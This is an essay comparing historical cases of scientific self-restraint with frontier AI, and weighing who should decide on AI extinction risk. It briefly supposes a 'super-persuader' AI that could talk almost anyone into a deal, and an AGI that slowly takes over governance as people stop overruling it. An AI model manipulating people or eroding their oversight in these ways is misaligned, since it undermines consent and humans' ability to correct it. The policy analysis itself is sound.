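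Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, is less satisfied with how the scientists decided. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and the scientists had strong reasons to want the bomb to go ahead. He points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which the explosion was three times as large as the 5 megatons American scientists had predicted. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other form.

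Ord argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation needed to be below 1 percent, and that Castle Bravo makes such confidence hard to justify. The comparison is a little harsh, because the 1946 report used deliberately exaggerated estimates of the dangers and the Bravo prediction had no similar margin. But his remedies would have required few resources: one team to argue against proceeding and another to check the problem independently.

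Physicists made a more basic mistake around 2000, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start a new particle collider. Experts assessed whether the collider might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One of their calculations, based on the Moon's survival, showed only that the risk was below about 1 in 10,000 over ten years, yet they called this "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase after Kent objected, though they still thought physical theory ruled out the disaster. Kent wants experts with no stake in an experiment to help assess its risks, and wants society to agree beforehand on how much risk is acceptable, as British regulators did for nuclear plants.

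### Biologists stop their own experiments

Recombinant DNA research combines genes from different organisms. In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts how the microbiologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan from Berg's student and telephoned Berg to object, because he worried about putting the virus's genes into a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

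Berg put off the experiment, and in 1974 he and other leading biologists asked researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying ones, including some they wanted to do themselves. About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to end the pause, which had lasted about six months, and to use stricter containment for more dangerous work. Fredrickson quotes one participant who described the hazards and benefits as "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance". Nobody could calculate the risk, because the only way to learn much about it was to do experiments.

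In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan calls the scientists' halt to recombinant DNA research the classic example of a true moratorium. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders in 1976. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the research over several years, but none became law.

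The guidelines changed what scientists did even without a law. In early 1977, Axel Ullrich at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that the NIH had provisionally approved but not yet certified. After his laboratory learned of the mistake, he destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier. That carrier was technically inferior and less safe, so following the rule made the experiment slightly more dangerous. The laboratory's directors then announced the result at a press conference without mentioning the breach.

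### A citizens' jury in Cambridge

The biologists at Asilomar had settled the terms of their research largely among themselves, but Harvard's plan for a special laboratory drew residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, into the debate. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the city council held two crowded hearings and then voted 5–4 in July 1976 for a three-month moratorium on work that needed the two highest levels of containment, P3 and P4. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

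The city manager appointed a review board of residents. The Harvard Crimson reported nine members when he announced it, though later reports put the number at seven or eight. They included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician. According to Cambridge Day, none had experience in biology research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would.

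The board recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories, subject to conditions. The elected council made the final decision in February 1977. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Mayor Alfred Vellucci first proposed a complete ban, then joined the other eight councillors in accepting the board's recommendations.

The city's rules went further than the NIH's. They required seats for laboratory technicians on the oversight committees and safety training for workers, according to the National Library of Medicine. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) describes a new citizens' committee that was monitoring the research by December 1977. That month, The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that the NIH was already considering looser guidelines.

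This is good evidence that laypeople can handle a technical dispute if they have months to study it. Scientists on both sides praised the board's work, and Cambridge later became a world centre of biotechnology, so the rules did not drive the field away. But this was a single board in a university city. Cambridge Day also judges that the scientists in favour of the research had the more polished argument, an advantage that could matter more in a dispute where one side has billions of dollars.

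### Paying for more dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Scientists hope to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic, but a modified virus could cause one if it escaped. In 2011, two research groups announced that they had modified a deadly bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets.

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu samples at government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them.

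Experts disagreed about the danger. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work on flu in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, calculated a chance far below one in a billion. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 100,000, even though both sides could draw on records of laboratory accidents. There are no comparable records for estimating the risk of extinction from AI.

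The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began requiring a special review before it funded the riskiest projects. Only a handful went through that review, and critics complained that the government kept the reviewers' reasoning secret. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding again for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a stricter policy.

A funding pause does not stop researchers who don't need the money. Cook-Deegan describes how, after the US government stopped funding research on in vitro fertilisation, private clinics continued the work with patients' fees and officials lost their most direct means of influencing it. AI companies rely mostly on private money, so withholding research grants would hardly slow them.

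### Mirror life

The proteins in every known organism are built mainly from left-handed molecules, and DNA contains right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and predators recognise other organisms partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not stop a mirror bacterium from spreading through people, animals and plants.

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support the attempt, unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. Some had worked towards creating mirror cells, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up the goal. The scientists based their case on biological arguments rather than a calculated probability, and thought creating such an organism was at least a decade away.

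The scientists' request has no legal force and no end date. It's too early to call it a success, since nobody yet knows how to build a mirror bacterium. Holding back also gives up fairly little, because chemists can make individual mirror molecules, which might be useful as long-lasting drugs, without making a living cell. The scientists wanted research on those molecules to continue.

### Cloning as a precedent

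*AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2023) uses human cloning as evidence that societies can slow or stop a technology if they choose to. After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned the first sheep from an adult cell, President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people, and many countries banned human cloning. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human, although the United States never passed a national ban.

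Restraint on human cloning disproves the claim that people will inevitably build whatever they can. Lazar and Pascal give it only a sentence and do not ask why the restraint held. A likely reason, which Cook-Deegan supplies, is that in 1997 it was hard to imagine an urgent medical need to clone anyone, so few companies or governments gave up anything they wanted.

A similar norm against creating gene-edited babies failed in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A court later sent him to prison. Other scientists could condemn him and tighten the rules after the norm failed, but nobody could do that after an existential catastrophe.

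### Which conditions AI meets

The next table compares AI with four of these cases. The entries are broad judgements.

| Condition | Atomic bomb | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function | Mirror life | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few developers | Yes | At first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low commercial value | Yes | At first | Yes | So far | No |
| Visible facilities | Large but secret | Only special laboratories | Partly | No | Yes, but not the work inside |
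| Mostly public funding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Feared rival | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Did developers hold back? | No | Yes | Partly | So far | Only briefly |

The atomic bomb had few developers, public funding and almost no commercial value, all of which should have made restraint easier, but the United States built it for fear that Germany would do so first. Inside Science reports that Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942. Ord thinks racing was reasonable given what the Americans knew. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail. American officials who cite China to oppose an AI slowdown could also be overestimating a rival, though they have better evidence of its progress because China openly releases strong models.

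How visible the facilities are seems to matter less than the other conditions. Biologists could have done many of the forbidden experiments in ordinary laboratories, but most complied because they wanted to keep their grants and their colleagues' respect. AI data centres are much easier to find, but stopping would cost their owners far more than it cost the biologists, who agreed to their halt before recombinant DNA had an industry.

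Berg and his colleagues, who made the 1974 appeal, stopped their own experiments before working out the rules, whereas the AI employees who wrote the letter of July 2026 promised nothing about their own companies' speed. If a few leading AI companies stopped a specific kind of work, as the biologists did, they would test whether others would follow. They might first need protection from competition law.

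### When restraint costs lives

Restricting a technology can also cause deaths. After Germany decided in 2011 to phase out nuclear power, its utilities burned more coal and other fossil fuels. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the resulting air pollution caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. At that rate, the closures would save lives overall only if they prevented more than about 11,000 deaths from nuclear accidents each decade.

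Nuclear power was already supplying electricity when Germany restricted it, so the loss was immediate. The six-month halt on recombinant DNA research probably led to few deaths, because no treatment was ready. Bacteria-made human insulin did not reach patients until 1982, and diabetics could use animal insulin in the meantime. Pausing today's medical AI would be more like restricting nuclear power, because it is already in use. Delaying superintelligence would cause deaths only if it could deliver cures that safer systems could not, and only once those cures would have reached patients.

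The wording of a restriction affects how long people go without the benefits it blocks. Cook-Deegan describes a technique that could let some women avoid passing on mitochondrial disease, a group of inherited disorders that can kill young children. The technique makes a heritable genetic change, and German law made such changes a crime. In the United States, the NIH's advisory committee had said only that it would not "at present" consider proposals for such changes, so it could reopen the question without a new law. Britain legalised a form of the treatment in 2015, and doctors there had reported eight births by 2025.

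A temporary restriction can also last for years through neglect. American rules required an ethics board to review in vitro fertilisation research before the government could fund it. The board lost its budget and stopped work in 1980, and nobody replaced it. This blocked government funding for more than a decade, although nobody had voted for a ban. The Sanders-Casar bill's pause on advanced AI could continue for years in the same way.

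## Who should decide

At Asilomar, biologists wrote the rules for their own research. In Cambridge, an elected council decided after a board of residents studied the question. The heads of a few companies now set the pace of AI, though governments could overrule them. Independent experts, citizens voting directly and humanity as a whole, including people not yet born, also have some claim to decide.

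### Consent to a risk of death

A surgeon who operates on a patient without asking does wrong even if the operation succeeds. By the same reasoning, nobody may impose a risk of death on others without their authorisation. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If a company builds superintelligence, she bears the risk along with everyone else.

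*Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas 2025) separates three roles a person can have in a risk: deciding on it, benefiting from it and bearing it. A mountain climber has all three, and so does the head of an AI company. The girl bears the risk and might benefit from it, but she doesn't decide on it. Republican political theory calls this domination, because someone else can make a decision that harms her and she has no say in it. She has this complaint even if the company is careful.

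The usual objection to requiring everyone's consent is that it would forbid almost everything. Every driver slightly raises the risk of death for pedestrians without asking them. Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people who oppose advanced AI on moral principle would struggle to avoid hypocrisy, because AI only raises the possibility that others may die. Unanimity is also impossible in practice. If all but one in a million of the world's eight billion people agreed to a launch, 8,000 people could still veto it. Patients waiting for a cure could just as reasonably veto a delay.

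Defenders of consent reply that scale and irreversibility make AI different from driving. Most people who bear the risks of traffic also use roads, insurers compensate victims, and a town can lower its speed limit after too many deaths. After an extinction, nobody would be left to compensate or to change the rule. The risk to each person may also be much larger. A 1 percent chance of extinction over ten years is about ten times the risk of dying on British roads when HSE set its limits.

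This reply shows that AI needs more authorisation than driving does, but unanimity is still unworkable. The reply supports a weaker requirement, that the decision come from a procedure people have reason to accept even when it goes against them. Drivers obey speed limits they dislike partly because elected lawmakers set them for everyone and can change them. The girl in Azerbaijan has no such reason to accept a decision made by a company in San Francisco or by the US Congress.

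Compensation could partly replace consent. Bostrom and colleagues propose a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers would consider paying people for being exposed to a risk of harm, especially when nobody could compensate them afterward. At the American value of a statistical life, paying eight billion people for a 1 percent risk of death would cost $800 trillion, about ten times what the world produced in 2017. People in poorer countries would probably accept less, but no developer could afford even a small fraction of the total.

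The paper therefore suggests sharing the gains if AI goes well. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5 percent of its output would give everyone an income of $40,000 a year. That would transform the girl's life, but she would get nothing if AI killed her. The paper also warns that charging innovators for the harm they do to outsiders, without rewarding the good they do, could discourage useful work.

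Even real consent could lose its value if an AI could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. Bostrom and colleagues call such an AI a "super-persuader" and suggest that a person's agreement might then count only if she had a capable AI adviser of her own. If they are right, it is better to ask the public about superintelligence before companies build systems that can influence the answer.

### A say for everyone affected

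A more modest principle gives everyone affected by a decision a say in it, but not a veto. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the case for making a decision democratically is stronger when the decision helps or harms outsiders, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort. The safety standard for releasing a very powerful model meets all three conditions, whereas a chatbot's tone of voice usually does not, since a user who dislikes it can often switch to another chatbot.

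The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that nobody can know whom a decision will affect until it is made. Strictly applied, the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it therefore includes everyone it might affect. This suits decisions about extinction risk, which could affect everyone, though it seems absurd for a new bus route.

The electorate for that decision would be the whole world, and no such electorate exists. A referendum in the United States would leave out about 96 percent of the people at risk. In a worldwide vote, India and China would together have more than a third of the votes, and people there had the weakest preference for safety over innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. People who support a worldwide vote because they expect it to favor caution may therefore be disappointed.

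Critics of direct democracy say that voters are uninformed, short-sighted and national in outlook, and there is evidence for each complaint. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* cites polling in which more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, the leader of the slaveholding Confederacy, positively than negatively. Masley suspects that some confused him with Thomas Jefferson. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on disaster preparation, although each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Preventing an AI catastrophe is an extreme case of preparation, because voters would see nothing happen if it worked.

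Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, defend the public's judgement. They point out that citizens show little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change, and that many experts complain the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. This is good evidence against the view that voters would ignore an extinction risk, but it doesn't show that they weigh risks well. Public caution can also do harm, as in Germany, where closing nuclear plants probably led to more deaths.

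They also argue that large, diverse groups make better decisions than small groups of able people. A theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet shows when adding people helps. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a system is safe, and each has an independent 55 percent chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 84 percent of the time. If each person's chance is 45 percent, that falls to about 16 percent. Adding voters therefore helps only if each is more likely to be right than wrong, and it helps much less if they all rely on the same misleading source.

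Cremer and Kemp rely on a different result, by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which people who approach a problem in varied ways outperform the best individual problem-solvers. But in that model everyone wants the same thing and can recognise a better answer when someone finds it. People who disagree about superintelligence often want different things, and they might not find out who was right until it is too late.

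Ignorance is the easiest of the three complaints to remedy, because a group can study. The residents on the Cambridge board learned enough in four months to impress scientists on both sides. But study does not give foreigners a vote, and it may not make anyone care more about the distant future.

### What developers may do with their own property

Developers' strongest claim to decide is that they know their systems best, though they stand to gain a great deal from releasing them. They can also appeal to property rights, since a company owns its computers and normally needs no permission to use them. Their third claim is the freedom to innovate, since many good inventions were unpopular at first and a society that put every new idea to a vote would have fewer of them.

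Masley extends the argument from freedom to warn about the word "democratic". He contrasts a pluralist democracy, which lets people with very different values live together, with a "homogenizing" one, which imposes the majority's values on everyone. Suppose a town that is 80 percent Catholic and 10 percent Muslim votes on everything anyone builds there. The Muslims buy land for a mosque, but the majority refuses permission because they think it would teach a false religion. The vote is democratic in one sense, but it denies the minority an ordinary freedom.

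He sees the same impulse in the claim that nobody is asking for data centres, even though about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily. He thinks a product should be allowed to exist if a quarter of people like it, half hate it and the rest don't care. He also doubts that chatbots would improve if the public voted on their opinions, because a model that matched the median American would express uncertainty about evolution.

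The mosque is a more sympathetic example than a data centre, because most democracies give religious freedom special protection, while towns routinely refuse permission to build factories. Masley thinks that data centres impose no more on their neighbours than other industries do, and much of the dispute depends on whether he is right. A reader added that many voters would ban fast food. If so, minorities need rights that a majority cannot vote away.

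Masley does not extend this freedom to existential risks. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether AI puts extremely powerful weapons within easy reach, just as they should over whether their neighbours own nuclear weapons. This distinction is sound, because property and liberty give developers a strong claim to decide what most AI products do and who may buy them, but only a weak claim to build something that could kill people who never used it.

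Another argument for leaving companies alone is that their pursuit of profit serves society. Ovadya and colleagues reply that this may hold if companies pay for the harm they cause others, which usually requires government action. No fine could make a company pay for human extinction, so the argument fails for that risk.

### Experts who define the danger

Independent experts can judge technical evidence without the same financial interest in the answer. Bostrom and colleagues explain that competence matters because a leader who cannot follow a technical argument has to treat AI as a black box and choose between experts who contradict one another. That leader may choose the most confident expert, or the one with the most convenient advice.

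Expertise has limits, though. A 2023 article in The Conversation argues that the scientists at Asilomar left out questions of cost and access that a wider group would have raised, and that including them might have made recent gene therapies for sickle cell disease affordable. A meeting in 1975 probably could not have made treatments affordable half a century later, but the general point is right, since a virologist has no special authority on who should be able to afford a treatment.

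Cremer and Kemp argue, more fundamentally, that a narrow group of scholars decided what counts as an existential risk in the first place. In Bostrom's later work, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it permanently fails to reach "technological maturity", something close to the greatest possible control over nature. This definition puts a billion years of sustainable and fair living without major new technology in the same category as extinction, which few people outside the field would do.

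The paper traces this to an approach that values technologically enhanced future beings, aims for the greatest total wellbeing and gives enormous weight to the distant future. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of moral theories that includes maximizing total wellbeing. The field is concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and it depends heavily on technology fortunes. Open Philanthropy, a funder founded by two billionaires, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021.

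According to Cremer and Kemp, these values affect the advice. Someone who regards technological stagnation as a catastrophe will look for ways to build advanced AI safely and will rarely ask whether to build it. This criticism was fair in 2021 but is now dated, because many of the people most worried about extinction demand a pause or a ban. It also does little to weaken warnings about extinction itself, since Cremer and Kemp accept that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction.

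Calculations of how long to delay AI progress depend heavily on how much weight future people get. Experts can work out what follows from each weight, but they have no special authority to choose the weight for everyone else.

### Governments and emergency powers

Elected governments have a better claim to make that choice. They can bind every company in their territory, courts can check them and voters can remove them. Yet in a 2020 survey described in The Conversation, only 8.5 percent of Americans mostly or very much trusted Congress to look after society's interests in the development of AI, compared with 9.5 percent for Facebook. Voters also could not punish a government that allowed human extinction.

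Fear of extinction could also give governments too much power. Cremer and Kemp warn of a "Stomp Reflex", in which leaders use a threat to justify secrecy and emergency powers that they then keep. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and it became a basis for mass surveillance. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, after adjusting for the size of the disaster. The powers may not have caused the deaths, since badly run governments may both rely on such powers and handle disasters poorly.

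This is a reason to limit emergency powers over AI, not to avoid them altogether. A suspension that expires unless an official justifies renewing it, as in the FRONTIER Act, is much harder to abuse than an open-ended one.

### Whether to build it at all

Most proposals for public involvement assume that companies will build very powerful AI and address what rules should apply. Lazar and Pascal argue that the public should first decide whether it wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median person. They call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for a few companies to pursue AGI on their own.

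Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that asks the public how a chatbot should answer political questions has accepted an input, but it still decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers, and its investors will influence both decisions. If the public did want AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want governments to fund a large public developer alongside the private ones, so that profit did not determine every choice.

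Besides extinction, they worry that a society could lose its democracy without any AI disobeying an order. AGI that worked perfectly would be better than most people at writing and enforcing rules, so schools, companies and government agencies would be tempted to let it govern. People might later let it set their priorities too. They could keep the legal power to overrule it but stop using that power, much as people who supervise automated machines stop paying attention.

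"Do you want AGI?" is a hard question to put to the public because it is vague. A voter might want the medical research but not the automated government, and definitions of AGI vary as much as definitions of superintelligence. Companies have also come much closer to building AGI since the essay appeared, so the public would now be deciding whether to stop. A general yes would not authorise any particular level of risk either, so the public would need to answer more specific questions, such as how large a chance of catastrophe it would accept and for what benefit.

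### What a good process needs

Bostrom and colleagues try to set standards for such decisions without choosing a political philosophy. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change anyone's existing views. For example, people should see a stronger case for a guaranteed income if it would cost only 5 percent of a vastly larger economy, however much they care about economic equality today.

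Their criteria for good policy fall into four groups:

- **Efficiency:** safe AI arrives reasonably soon, society avoids chaos, and someone can stabilise the situation if cooperation between countries is about to fail catastrophically.
- **Allocation:** everyone who bears the risk shares in the benefits, and wealth and power do not shift more suddenly than necessary.
- **Population:** nobody mistreats AI systems that can suffer, or creates so many digital minds that they overwhelm elections or the economy.
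- **Process:** decision-makers understand the technology, show good judgement, act quickly and can adapt old rules.

These criteria favour different deciders. Companies do well on speed and technical understanding but have little reason to share the benefits with a village in Azerbaijan. A worldwide assembly would have more reason to share them, but would be slower and understand the technology less well. The criteria can also conflict. The paper suggests that it might help if one actor had enough power to stabilise the world in an emergency, but it also says power should remain widely spread. It does not say how much of one to give up for the other.

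The paper's alternative to faster government is to slow AI down until existing institutions can keep up. Slowing down would be useful even to someone unsure how dangerous AI is, because it would give more people time to take part in the decision. Britain took six years to settle its limits on nuclear risk, while frontier AI companies now replace their best models within months.

### Levels of public control

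Public involvement can range from a suggestion box to a binding vote. Ovadya and colleagues sort it into six levels, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. The table applies these six levels to the release of a frontier model.

| Level | Who has the power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone | The chief executive chooses the safety standard |
| 1 | The public advises | A citizens' panel recommends a risk limit, which the company interprets |
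| 2 | The public drafts the rule | The panel's limit applies unless the company vetoes it under criteria set in advance |
| 3 | The public's decision binds | The company must follow the limit if it is feasible |
| 4 | Binding decisions start automatically | A new panel meets whenever a model crosses a capability threshold |
| 5 | The public also controls the process | Public bodies decide when panels meet and how they work |

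A higher level is not always better, because a binding decision commits the company to a mistake if the participants are unrepresentative, poorly informed or easy to manipulate. Ovadya and colleagues therefore judge a process by its quality, by whether the company can legally and practically bind itself to the result, and by whether the public trusts it.

Trials so far have stayed near the bottom of the scale on the most important questions. In 2023, Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with the company's own. A research model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests, and Anthropic later used one of the principles in a commercial model. Ovadya and colleagues place this trial at about level 1 because Anthropic decided what to do with the results.

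Meta used deliberative polling, in which a representative sample answers questions, studies balanced material, discusses it with experts and then answers again. About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in its 2023 forum on generative AI. Most accepted chatbots that behave like humans, provided users know they are talking to a machine. The forum was also at level 1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 for individual posts, where its rulings bind the company, but its broader policy advice is not binding and it was not designed to represent the public.

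These trials show that ordinary people can give companies usable answers about how a chatbot should behave. Participants made no decisions about the speed of frontier development or the chance of extinction, so the trials provide little evidence about how the public would handle either.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen people to study a question for weeks or months and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country relax its near-total ban on abortion. The following year, 66 percent of voters approved removing the ban from the constitution. This process gave a small group time to learn about the issue before all voters could decide. Cremer and Kemp want policies on existential risk to go first to assemblies and then to a wider group of citizens for approval.

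A citizens' assembly would be well suited to choosing a maximum acceptable risk, or deciding which benefits could justify a higher one, because these are mainly questions of value and do not change with every new model. It would be poorly suited to urgent decisions, such as whether a company should restart a training run. Whoever writes the question and picks the expert witnesses can also steer the result, and many of the people who know most about AI work for AI companies.

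Abortion was also a familiar subject, and Ireland could decide on it for itself. A world assembly of 1,000 people, chosen in proportion to population, would have about 40 Americans. It could show what a varied group of informed people think, but the US government probably wouldn't obey it.

Sharing power also means including people whose views the organisers dislike. In an interview that Masley quotes, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman described how Google spent two years setting up a nine-member outside ethics board. The board had no legal power to block a technology, and it collapsed within about a week, after protests over a conservative member's views on gay and transgender people. A board that represented the world would include many people with similar views.

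### Licensing by a regulator

Under a licensing system, a company must satisfy a regulator before it trains or releases a powerful model. Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in 2023. Drug companies must similarly show that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. A regulator could decide whether a model meets a limit that elected lawmakers have set, which would keep the choice of values separate from the technical judgement.

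Licensing can only be as reliable as the tests it is based on, and the tests for frontier AI are immature. Regulators can also depend too much on the companies they oversee. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. AI regulators would face similar pressure to rely on company staff, who have the most experience with the models.

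Regulators can also be too cautious. The public sees the deaths an approved drug causes but not the deaths of people waiting for a delayed one, so officials have more to fear from approving a drug too soon than too late. Some bias towards caution is reasonable for extinction risks, but it could do real harm if the same agency also licensed ordinary medical software. A national regulator also cannot refuse a licence to a foreign company that never enters its market.

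### Speaking for people not yet born

Future people have the most at stake in an existential risk but cannot vote. Some countries have appointed officials to speak for them. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but cannot block anything. Israel's parliament created a similar commission in 2001 and let it lapse after its first commissioner's term. Hungary created an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and merged the post into another office a few years later. Governments can close these offices easily because future people can't object.

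A proxy also has to guess what future people would want. They would presumably want to exist, which favours caution, but they might also want to inherit advanced medicine. It is also unclear how much weight to give them. Few living people would accept counting every possible future person as much as a living one, because the proxy would then win every vote and could demand a delay of millions of years to remove a small risk.

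A limited power to delay seems more workable. A commissioner could require a government to explain how a decision on AI would affect the chance of extinction, and could postpone the decision for a few months while others checked the explanation. This would make the risk harder to ignore, though it would not protect future people from a government determined to take it.

### Letting things run

All of these designs take time to build, and AI companies keep working in the meantime. Lazar and Pascal describe the pursuit of AGI as a choice that societies are already making "passively, by default". No parliament voted for it and no official signed an order, but someone at each company approves the next training run and has the final say where no binding rule applies.

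Public officials share responsibility for leaving the decision to AI companies. A president who relies on voluntary promises has chosen to let companies judge their own risks, and so has a committee chair who never schedules a vote on an AI bill. They may have good reasons, such as doubts about the danger or about the bill. Voters can ask them to defend those reasons, as they would if the officials had openly voted for the same outcome.
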